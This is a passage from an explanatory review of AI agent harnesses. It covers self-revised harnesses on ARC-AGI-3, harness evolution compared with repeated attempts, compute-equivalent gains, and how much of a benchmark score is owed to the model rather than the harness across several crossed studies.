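Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, used separate games for revising harnesses and measuring their performance. Each model wrote its own harness for ARC-AGI-3, played five development games with it and received the records of those runs. It then revised the harness, played again and revised it once more, without human edits. All three versions also played 20 other public games, whose results the model never received. The study made three independent attempts with each of nine combinations of model and reasoning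 effort, for a total of 27 harnesses.

The initial versions scored from zero to nearly perfect. Two revisions raised the average by 8.42 points on the development games, but by only 2.80 points (interval −1.44 to 7.35) on the 20 games kept out of revision. The averages on the two sets were close before revision (26.13 and 24.54), so easier development games are unlikely to explain the larger gain. On the 20 games kept out of revision, 15 harnesses improved and 12 got worse.

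In one attempt with GPT-5.6 Sol, a revision that changed how the harness handled memory, observations and its action budget raised the held-out score from 29.24 to 53.56. In another attempt, the model replaced a chain of linked responses with independent calls and a limited memory. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score also fell, from 43.95 to 21.99. The lower score is expected given the experiments on retained reasoning, although other changes in the same revisions may have contributed.

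Each model could have kept its existing harness, but none ever did, and all 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that keeping whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games would have given an average gain of 4.53 points on the held-out games (interval 0.81 to 8.68) and reduced the number of harnesses that got worse from 12 to 5. This rule is best-of-n selection applied to harnesses, with the development score as the check. They devised it after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test.

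Most versions played each game only once, so individual gains and losses are uncertain. Across ten repeats with one harness, the average scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. The study also tried only two revisions, so it can't show how a longer search would do. It still shows that improvement on the tasks a designer studied can be a poor guide to improvement on others.

Better harnesses for these games exist. Tycho, a harness developed with human guidance, scored 100 on every public game with Claude Opus 5. The twice-revised harnesses that Opus 5 wrote for itself at the same effort setting averaged 39.95 on the 20 held-out games. The comparison favours Tycho because its developers used all the public games when choosing its policy, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 60-point gap.

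### Evolution against repeated attempts

A search over harnesses runs the benchmark many times, and the same budget could be used for more attempts at each task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared these two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving every method five rounds or attempts. For harness evolution, they used Lin and colleagues' loop without the step that looks up existing harnesses. They also tried rewriting the harness separately for each task.

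| Method (average of three models) | Without tests | With tests: solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Successive retries | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the starting harness scored about 68%. Evolving a shared harness therefore gained nothing without tests, and with tests it did worse than trying five times. Most of the apparent benefit with tests came from having several attempts. With only one attempt per task, the evolved harness scored 69.7%, about two points above the starting harness.

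This comparison could be unfair to evolution, because a team runs the search only once and can then reuse the harness on new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving the harness on 45 tasks, choosing a version on another 10 and scoring it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Their search was short, though, with five rounds and one run per task, while Lin and colleagues used ten rounds and at least two runs. Each test task is worth almost three percentage points, so the result rules out a large gain but not a small one.

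Harness evolution did much better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, the agent could rewrite its harness at any point during a game, with a budget of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it retried with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could rewrite the memory, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 under the same three conditions. On one game, tr87, Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 when it could change memory, tools and instructions. On five simulators and strategy games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, rewriting the harness over a 12-hour run raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

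These gains are consistent with the weak transfer that Lehmann and Vahdati found. Lehmann and Vahdati tested revised harnesses on unfamiliar games, while the agents in Wang and colleagues' test revised the harness for the game they were already playing. A program that tracks changes on the board can help on the next level even if it is useless in every other game. This resembles Astra writing a maze solver and then adding a combat solver, except that the agents in Wang and colleagues' test save their new tools as part of the harness.

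## Can a better harness stand in for a bigger model?

In Wang and Huang's tests, the 0.75-billion-parameter model under Mingbird scored higher than the 1.9-billion-parameter model did under any of the other four harnesses. Comparisons like this suggest that we could measure leverage by how much extra training would have raised the score by the same amount, instead of by points on a benchmark.

### The compute-equivalent gain

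Davidson and colleagues call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. They count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, and calculate the gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
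3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

A gain of 5 means the enhancement improved the score as much as five times the training compute would have. The method assumes that developers train every model as efficiently as possible, since otherwise the ratio would partly reflect inefficient training.

Toolformer, the model fine-tuned to use a calculator and other tools, has 6.7 billion parameters and took about $1.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP to train. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no tools, took about $3.1\times10^{23}$. Toolformer still scored higher on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about time. Since GPT-3's training compute was not enough to match Toolformer without tools, $C'$ must be larger than that:

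$$\frac{C'}{C} > \frac{3.1\times10^{23}}{1.5\times10^{22}} \approx 20$$

This is only a lower bound, because the comparison doesn't show how much further beyond GPT-3 a model without tools would have to go.

Even the bound is uncertain, because Toolformer is a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, which comes from a different family than GPT-3. If GPT-3's training used compute inefficiently, a better-trained model without tools might have matched Toolformer with less than 20 times the compute. The calculation also leaves out the compute used to build the tools, one of which was itself a question-answering system. The gain applies only to those tests. In translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it had a translation tool, so its gain there was about 1.

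### Why some of the estimates are so large

When no larger model provides a direct comparison, Davidson and colleagues sometimes fit a curve to the scores of models without the enhancement. If the score rises by $b$ points for every tenfold increase in training compute, then

$$\frac{C'}{C} = 10^{(p^*-p)/b}$$

The slope $b$ is in the exponent, so a small error in it changes the estimated gain a lot. LATS, the agent that searches a tree of possible actions, scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. GPT-4 had scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 there, with an estimated ten times the training compute, so $b$ is 15 points and the formula gives a gain of $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. If the slope were 30 points, the gain would be only about 20. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate of 400 very uncertain, because they had only two models to draw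 the line from.

A huge gain can therefore mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark, not that the enhancement is very good. The formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark for one combination of cleaner training data and majority voting. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausible and used more cautious bounds in their summary.

Most of the estimates are above 5, and several are above 20. Some of the enhancements also make the model much more expensive to run.

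| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and time; about 1 on translation | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark; about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | About 9 on several benchmarks | 10 times |
| LATS agent | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
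| Verifier that rates 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 times |

The verifier uses so much compute because the model generates 100 solutions and a second model has to process them all. Its gain of 26 takes 200 times the inference compute, a very different tradeoff from Toolformer's.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well. The estimate for chain of thought also depends heavily on the choice of models. The figure of 9 comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. When they repeated the calculation with a different family of models, they got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the formula gave a meaningless 0.05.

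These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, so they are best read as historical. The closest later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), is a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10 for early reasoning models on three science and maths benchmarks. It compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, so the gain includes the effect of further training and is not leverage on fixed weights. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures gains by experiment, but for training methods on a small version of GPT-2. Neither gives a compute-equivalent gain for a modern agent harness, which would be hard to calculate because a bare model scores zero on many agent tasks, however much training it has had.

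The reference curve also moves as training methods improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, suggests that the training compute needed for a given capability might be falling 60-fold a year. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction would take about nine months. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites much slower estimates of 2 to 6 times a year, at which the same reduction would take between 20 months and more than four years. At any of these rates, a twentyfold gain measured against GPT-3 would be much smaller against a model trained with today's methods.

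### Strong models building for a weak one

A more recent experiment, in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compares models directly, without the conversion into training compute. Stronger models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini to use on tasks from four benchmarks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or wants. A typical question might be where Anna thinks Ben will look for his keys if someone moved them after he left the room.

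Each builder worked in an ordinary coding environment with instructions, example code for calling GPT-5.4-mini, and a sample of 195 questions with answers. It could write any program, test it on the sample and revise it. A person then ran the finished harness on all 3,900 questions.

GPT-5.4-mini had an accuracy of 0.488 without a harness and averaged 0.763 with harnesses built by AI models, across 57 runs with 11 builder configurations. Every run beat the bare model, and the best harness, built by GPT-5.5, reached 0.912. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a harness, considerably below the smaller model's average with one. A harness designed by people did best, at 0.939 with the same small model, although two of the study's researchers had helped design it.

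Keeping most questions hidden prevents a builder from getting a high score by storing the answers. It also exposes a harness tuned too closely to the sample. The harnesses showed little sign of this overfitting, since the best score on the sample was on average only 2.1 percentage points higher than the final score.

The final test probably included the 195 sample questions. Qian and colleagues say they reserved the remaining 95% of the questions for the test, but 195 is exactly 5% of the 3,900 questions used for the final score. The overlap would make little difference, since even if the harness had stored all 195 answers, the average score would have risen by only a little over one point.

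The low baseline is a bigger problem. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.503 on BigToM and 0.412 on MMToM-QA, which both offer two answers per question, so guessing would score about 0.5. The below-chance score suggests that the model was misreading the questions or answering in the wrong format, and a better prompt might have fixed either. Every harness in the study enforced an answer format, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gain came from that alone.

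GPT-5.4 may have had the same trouble with the bare prompt, so a fairer test would give both models a harness. The study did this with Gemini-3.5-flash, which started well ahead of GPT-5.4-mini (0.761 against 0.488). With harnesses from the same five builders, the scores were 0.871 and 0.750, and with the human-designed harness they were 0.941 and 0.939. The smaller model caught up with the stronger one only when both had the human-designed harness, and both may then have been near the highest score these benchmarks allow.

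### Whose skill is it?

For 18 of the runs, Qian and colleagues also recorded what share of questions the harness answered with code or fixed rules alone. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, that share rounded to 100%, and the harness scored 0.879. GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing to that result, so the harness would have scored about the same with a much weaker model.

This is still leverage by the formula in the first section, because the weights stayed the same and the score went up by 39 points. But we learn very little about GPT-5.4-mini from it, because Opus 4.7 had worked out how to answer the questions and written its method down as a program. The objection to the reachability example applies more strongly here, since in that example the model at least had to look up the arrows.

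The program may also be less general than its score suggests. BigToM's designers generated its stories from templates, and the harnesses that recorded this used code to answer about 94% of its questions. The hidden questions come from the same templates as the sample, so a rule that exploits a template works as well on them. The rule might fail on a question about Ben's keys written in someone's own words. Qian and colleagues reply that finding such patterns is a real skill and not cheating. That is a good defence of the experiment as a test of builders, but it doesn't show that the small model could replace a larger one on theory-of-mind questions in general.

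One harness built by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored well (0.870) while leaving more than half of the questions to GPT-5.4-mini. Across the 18 runs, harnesses that answered more questions with code tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72), but the strongest builders also tended to write more of these rules. Among five runs by GPT-5.5, which answered 78% to 99% of questions with code, the best score came at 86%. So the correlation doesn't establish that replacing the model with code raises the score.

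In the most useful control, GPT-5.4-mini built harnesses for itself. It averaged 0.681 with them, which was better than GPT-5.4 without a harness and about half the gain it got from GPT-5.5's harnesses. No stronger model contributed to this improvement, although GPT-5.4-mini had labelled examples and time to experiment. More than 60% of the gain came from BigToM, where the average rose to 0.981. On MuMA-ToM, which involves conversations between several people and is the hardest of the four benchmarks to reduce to rules, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.474 with its own harnesses, compared with 0.469 without one and 0.857 with GPT-5.5's.

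The builder's reasoning effort also mattered. Harnesses built by Opus 4.7 averaged 0.711 at its lowest effort and 0.856 at its highest. Anyone reporting a leverage figure for a harness like this should therefore name both the builder and the model that runs inside it. Rerunning the harness with a very weak model, or with random answers in place of the model's replies, would also help, because if the score hardly changes, the harness is doing the task by itself.

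The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants correct answers at low cost. The strong model builds the harness once, and the harness can then run cheaply on any number of similar questions. The distinction matters when the questions change, because the small model has not learned anything from the strong one.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Size can also make up for a missing harness. When Gai and colleagues trained larger models to imitate a smaller one in a harness, the gap between them narrowed or closed. Many harnesses simply substitute one kind of computation for another, since the small model makes more calls or reasons for longer to make up for having had less training than a large one.

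Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied several ways of making this exchange. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about a factor of 10 in training compute. The price is usually 10 to 100 times more inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, turns this into a rough formula, partly to ask whether laws based on training compute can still work:

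$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \log_{10} C_{\text{train}} + 0.7\,\log_{10} k$$

Here $k$ is the factor by which inference compute increases. With 100 times the inference compute, a model should perform like one with about 25 times the training compute. Making up for a tenfold difference in training compute takes about 27 times the inference compute. The coefficient of 0.7 is an average over methods and tasks, so it can be badly wrong for a particular harness.

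MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. MIRI describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Counting tokens also overstates the extra computation a smaller model needs, because it does less computation per token. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the usual approximations: a model with $N$ parameters takes approximately $6ND$ FLOP to train on $D$ tokens and $2N$ FLOP to process one token when running. If developers increase $N$ and $D$ in proportion, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only four or five times the computation. This ignores the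 extra computation that long contexts require, and real models do not always follow that proportion.

Trading model size for more attempts can work even better when the harness can test the answers. Davidson and colleagues give the example of AlphaCode, a 2022 system that wrote many programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the example tests. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train. The smaller one made 1,000 times as many attempts, but each used about one-thirtieth of the compute, so it used only around 33 times as much inference compute in total.

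Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often people use the model. Developers pay for training once, but extra inference compute adds to the cost of every task. A research group with one hard problem might choose to run a small model a thousand times, while a company with millions of users would probably do better to train a larger one. Ord adds that extra inference compute can be reserved for the tasks that need it, whereas a larger model costs more on every task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the extra expense may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly.

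Returns also diminish. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that accuracy often rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% takes a hundred times the original amount. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the exchange works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

For some methods, more calls eventually stop helping. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Majority voting over ten attempts will sometimes pick the right answer by luck, but over a thousand attempts it will almost certainly pick the wrong one. Checking each attempt with a reliable test would instead find the right answer within a few attempts. An imperfect test will accept some wrong answers, as described in the previous section, and this also limits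 how much more attempts can help.

Ord doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because many techniques plateau well before that. These limits can change, since OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But o3 was a newly trained model, so its results don't show that a better harness could have taken the older model past its plateau.

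## How much of a benchmark score is due to the model and how much to the harness?

When a new model arrives with a new harness, a higher score could come from either. Holding one fixed isolates the effect of the other, but only for the model or harness held fixed. To measure how much each matters more generally, researchers use a crossed design, running every model under every harness on the same tasks, preferably several times. Recent crossed studies seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues found almost eight times as much variance between harnesses as between models, while *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* found that model effects covered a range about five times as wide as harness effects.

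### Splitting a score into parts

The clearest definitions come from the medical study by Wang and colleagues. Let $y_{mh\sigma}$ be the average score over all tasks for model $m$ under harness $h$ in run $\sigma$. Then

$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

- $\mu$ is the average of all the scores.
- $\alpha_m$, the model effect, is the model's average over all harnesses and runs, minus $\mu$.
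- $\beta_h$, the harness effect, is the harness's average over all models and runs, minus $\mu$.
- $\gamma_{mh}$, the interaction, is the difference between the pair's average score and $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$. It is positive when a harness suits a model unusually well.
- $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the difference between one run and the average for its pair.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models under three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness keeps the whole history and has no retries or checks. The improved one compresses the history, lists fewer tools and retries failed tool calls. The full one also checks each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. Each score below is the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

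| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

GLM-5.1 scored 65.5 under the full harness. The overall average (58.1), the model effect (+0.1) and the harness effect (+5.1) add up to about 63.2, so the interaction is the remaining +2.3.

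The variance of each effect, found by squaring it and averaging over the nine pairs, is 0.56 squared percentage points for the model, 16.67 for the harness and 1.81 for the interaction. The harness therefore accounts for 88% of the variance among these nine averages, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

### Harness variance already contains the interaction

Zhang and colleagues report two other quantities. Harness variance, HV, is how much one model's scores vary across harnesses. GLM-5.1 averages 58.17, and its three scores differ from that by −5.67, −1.67 and +7.33 points, so

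$$\mathrm{HV}(\text{GLM-5.1}) = \frac{32.11 + 2.78 + 53.78}{3} = 29.56$$

The same calculation gives 12.17 for GPT-5.4 and 13.72 for Kimi K2.6, and the average of the three is 18.48. Model variance (MV) is how much the scores vary across models under one harness. It is 1.72 for the minimal harness, 1.17 for the improved one and 4.22 for the full one, averaging 2.37. Dividing 18.48 by 2.37 gives the reported ratio of 7.8.

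Neither average isolates what its name suggests. With the model fixed, each score differs from that model's average by $\beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$. Squaring this and averaging over $n_M$ models and $n_H$ harnesses gives

$$\overline{\mathrm{HV}} = \frac{1}{n_H}\sum_h \beta_h^2 + \frac{1}{n_M n_H}\sum_{m,h}\gamma_{mh}^2$$

The cross terms $2\beta_h\gamma_{mh}$ disappear because each harness's interactions sum to zero across the models. In the example, the average HV of 18.48 is the sum of 16.67 for the harness and 1.81 for the interaction. Likewise, the average MV is the sum of 0.56 for the model and the same 1.81. So about three-quarters of the "model variance" in this experiment comes from the interaction.

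Wang and colleagues prove the general result. Both averages include the interaction, so only the separate effects of model and harness determine which is larger. A large interaction still brings their ratio closer to one, and without it the ratio here would be about 30. Adding the interaction to the average HV would count it twice. This is an easy mistake to make with the paper by Zhang and colleagues, because their formula for total variance uses "HV" for the harness effect alone.

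### How far to trust the ratio of 7.8

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because they scored almost the same on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That fits their thesis, which is limited to such closely matched models, but it also keeps model variance (MV) small. If we add a hypothetical fourth model that scores 20 points below the other three's average under every harness, the average MV rises to about 77, the average harness variance (HV) hardly changes, and the ratio of HV to MV falls from 7.8 to 0.23. A gap of just over 9 points would bring the ratio down to one.

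The choice of harnesses pushes the ratio up. The minimal harness leaves out features that the researchers expected to help, and the full one includes them all. If we drop the minimal harness, the ratio falls from 7.8 to 3.3. Zhang and colleagues say that 7.8 is not a universal figure.

They also count rank reversals, cases in which two models swap places when the harness changes. They find reversals in six of the nine possible comparisons (three pairs of models across three pairs of harnesses). GPT-5.4 leads under the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 under the improved one and GLM-5.1 under the full one.

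The six reversals are weaker evidence than they look. Six is the most possible with three harnesses, because if two models ever swap places, their order differs in exactly two of the three comparisons between harnesses. If each harness had ranked the models at random, all six reversals would still appear 47% of the time. Two of the six also depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 under the improved harness, which is one solved task in 200 attempts.

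For a model that solves 58% of its tasks, one run of 100 tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42/100}$, or about 4.9 points. Repeating the run on the same tasks does not remove the part of this error due to the choice of tasks. Some of that part cancels when two models attempt the same tasks, but the gaps between models under a single harness are only 0.5 to 5 points. The experiment therefore can't establish which model is best under any harness, or that their order depends on the harness.

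The harness effect is much more convincing. All three models improved at each step from minimal to full, with total gains of 8.5 to 13 points. The ratio was also high in each run separately (8.7 and 6.8). The two runs agree oddly closely, differing by at most one solved task in each of the nine pairings. Either nearly every task had the same result both times, or gains and losses almost cancelled in every pairing. The repeat runs may therefore understate how much such scores usually vary.

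### Studies in which the model matters more

Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of models and harnesses. They ran five open-weight models under five existing harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks. Each pairing attempted every task three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks fall into four groups: calculating clinical risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and working in a browser.

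| Task group | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs | HV/MV, five models | HV/MV, three of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Long histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| Data processing | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% | | |

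With all five models included, changing the model affected scores more than changing the harness in every group. The harness mattered most for long histories, which don't fit into one context window. In data processing, success was so rare that repeated runs of the same model and harness accounted for more of the variance than the choice of model.

Much of the harness effect came from whether a run produced an answer at all. For calculation and long histories, Wang and colleagues compared how much each model's answer rate varied across harnesses with how much its score varied on questions that every harness answered. The answer rate varied more in nine of the ten cases. In eight of them, scores on the shared questions differed by 2 to 6 points, while answer rates differed by as much as 54 points.

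The effect of a harness feature also depended on the model in this study. Wang and colleagues turned off the running plan in their own small harness. On the browser tasks, this lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by about 18 points, to nearly zero, but made no difference on average to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. No harness was best for every model, and the leading harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task group.

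*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a corrected version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, reports a second crossed experiment. Three open-weight models were each run under three harnesses on all 642 tasks. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a shell and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing, and have no such limit.

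| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the harness hardly affected accuracy, and only one of the six comparisons between harnesses was statistically significant. Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower under Pi than under the other two harnesses. The harness affected token use more than accuracy, at least for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent. Dan and colleagues attribute 2.7% of the variance in results to the model and 0.3% to the harness.

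*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* covers far more tasks, 6,627 from 54 benchmarks, and eight models ranging from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. In a statistical model that adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty, model effects have a range of 0.451 and harness effects 0.087, a ratio of 5.2. Squaring this ratio of ranges for a rough comparison with HV/MV would give about 27 in the model's favour.

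This design did not test every model with every harness. Each model ran under Terminus-2, a harness that works with models from any company, and under its own company's harness, so Codex never ran a Claude model. The reported ranges are calculated as if each harness added the same amount to every model's score, but that amount may depend on the model. On the paper's separate 82-task set, Claude Opus 4.8 solved four more tasks under Claude Code than under Terminus-2, while Kimi K2.6 solved two fewer. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to apply the average harness effect to every model.

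*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the model affects the score. Its main comparison ran nine models under the same harness, OpenCode, on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of only 1 to 2 points, and the models ranked in the same order every time.

This shows that the ranking is repeatable under OpenCode, but not that it would be the same under another harness. Some gaps look too large for a different harness to reverse easily. For example, GPT-5.2 beat Grok 4 on 98% of the tasks. But Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 54%, so a different harness might well change their order.

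### A large harness effect with no change in ranking

The largest harness effects come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that tests agents on nine benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues cite its results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified under two harnesses, SWE-agent and HAL Generalist, the second of which is not specialised for programming. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under SWE-agent and 34% under HAL Generalist. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12% respectively, and o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower under HAL Generalist.

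A loss of 34 points is 17 tasks out of 50, far too many to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say these gaps are much larger than the differences between models under either harness. That seems too strong, because Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are 22 points apart under both harnesses, even though the change of harness halved one score and cut the other by almost three-quarters. A buyer who saw only the HAL Generalist results would badly underestimate both models but still choose the better one. Only o4-mini was affected differently by the change, losing more points than the other two.

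### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The averages in the three coding and general-purpose studies can be compared once Harbor's effects are converted to percentage points, assuming its scores run from 0 to 1.

| Study | Gap between best and worst model | Gap between best and worst harness |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.8 points | 10.0 points |
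| Dan and colleagues | 8.5 points | 3.0 points |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 45.1 points | 8.7 points |

Changing the harness moves the average score by between 3 and 10 points across the studies, which is about a threefold range. The gaps between models vary by a factor of about 25, because one study picked near-identical models and another included both very small and very strong ones. The size of the harness effect relative to the model effect therefore differs widely between studies.

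The medical study shows the same dependence within a single experiment. Leaving out two of the five models, with the harnesses and tasks unchanged, raises HV/MV from 0.18 to 0.82 for the calculation tasks and from 0.64 to 1.45 for long histories. The second change reverses the conclusion about whether the model or the harness matters more.

The studies also compared different kinds of harness. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of one harness with important features removed. Dan and colleagues compared three finished products, all of which can do the basic job. HAL compared a specialised harness with a general one. We should expect scores to differ less between finished products than between a harness and a stripped-down version of it.

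The harness's effect also depends on how hard the tasks are. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% to 98% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which left little room for a harness to help. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 under Pi and 32 under OpenCode, a difference of 22 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points on the full set.

Finally, the percentages are shares of different totals. The 88% calculated from the table by Zhang and colleagues is a share of the variance among nine averages. The 0.3% from Dan and colleagues is a share of the variance among individual results, each recorded as solved or failed. Most of that variance doesn't come from differences between models or harnesses, since task difficulty accounts for 32% and another 65% remains after accounting for task, model and harness.

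We can put both studies on the same scale. When 58% of attempts succeed, individual results have a variance of $0.58 \times 0.42$, or about 2,430 squared percentage points. The harness effect of 16.67 found by Zhang and colleagues is 0.7% of that, and their model effect is about 0.02%. Converting in the other direction, the table from Dan and colleagues gives an HV/MV ratio of 0.22, close to the lower values in the medical study. The harness shares are therefore fairly similar (0.7% and 0.3%), while the model shares differ by a factor of more than 100.

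A share below 1% can still matter. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 0.7% of the variance corresponds to an average gain of 10 points from the minimal harness to the full one. The leftover 65% may also include some harness effects. Dan and colleagues counted one attempt per task for each pairing, so a harness that helps with some tasks and hurts with others would add to the leftover variance rather than to the harness's 0.3%.

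These ratios depend on which models are compared. The top few models often score alike, so someone choosing among them may gain more from a better harness than from switching models. But choosing Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-5-nano will usually raise the score more than improving the harness.

### Do different harnesses agree on which model is best?

For ranking models, the size of the harness effect matters less than whether harnesses favour different models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this using 29,923 runs from HAL. They define inter-scaffold reliability as the expected agreement between two harnesses that test the same models on the same $n$ tasks:

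$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n + \sigma_{MH}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ is the variance from models being better at different tasks, $\sigma_{MH}^2$ is the variance from the interaction between model and harness, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. The numerator contains the differences between models that would appear under both harnesses, and the denominator adds those that appear under only one. A value near 1 means the models have the same relative standing under both harnesses, and a value near 0 means the two harnesses' results are almost unrelated.

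The formula has no term for the harness effect itself, so a harness that lowers every model's score by 34 points does not lower $\rho$.

The estimates range from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 scientific programming tasks. The intervals are wide but don't overlap. So a model ranking from one harness is a fairly good guide to the ranking under another on CORE-Bench Hard, but may be a poor guide on Online-Mind2Web.

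A benchmark on which all the models are about equally good will get a low value even if the harnesses are not unusually different, because the variance between models is in the numerator. Hardy and colleagues recommend recalculating reliability whenever the set of models changes.

They also pooled the nine benchmarks and found no evidence that either models or harnesses had a larger overall effect. Harnesses did seem to make more difference to which tasks an agent solved, with an estimated 84% probability that task-specific variation was larger between harnesses than between models. Two harnesses can therefore have the same average score while solving different tasks.

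Leaderboards rank complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, more reliably than they rank the underlying models. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. A leaderboard might therefore show convincingly that GPT-5 in one harness beats Claude in another, without showing which model would win if both used the same harness.

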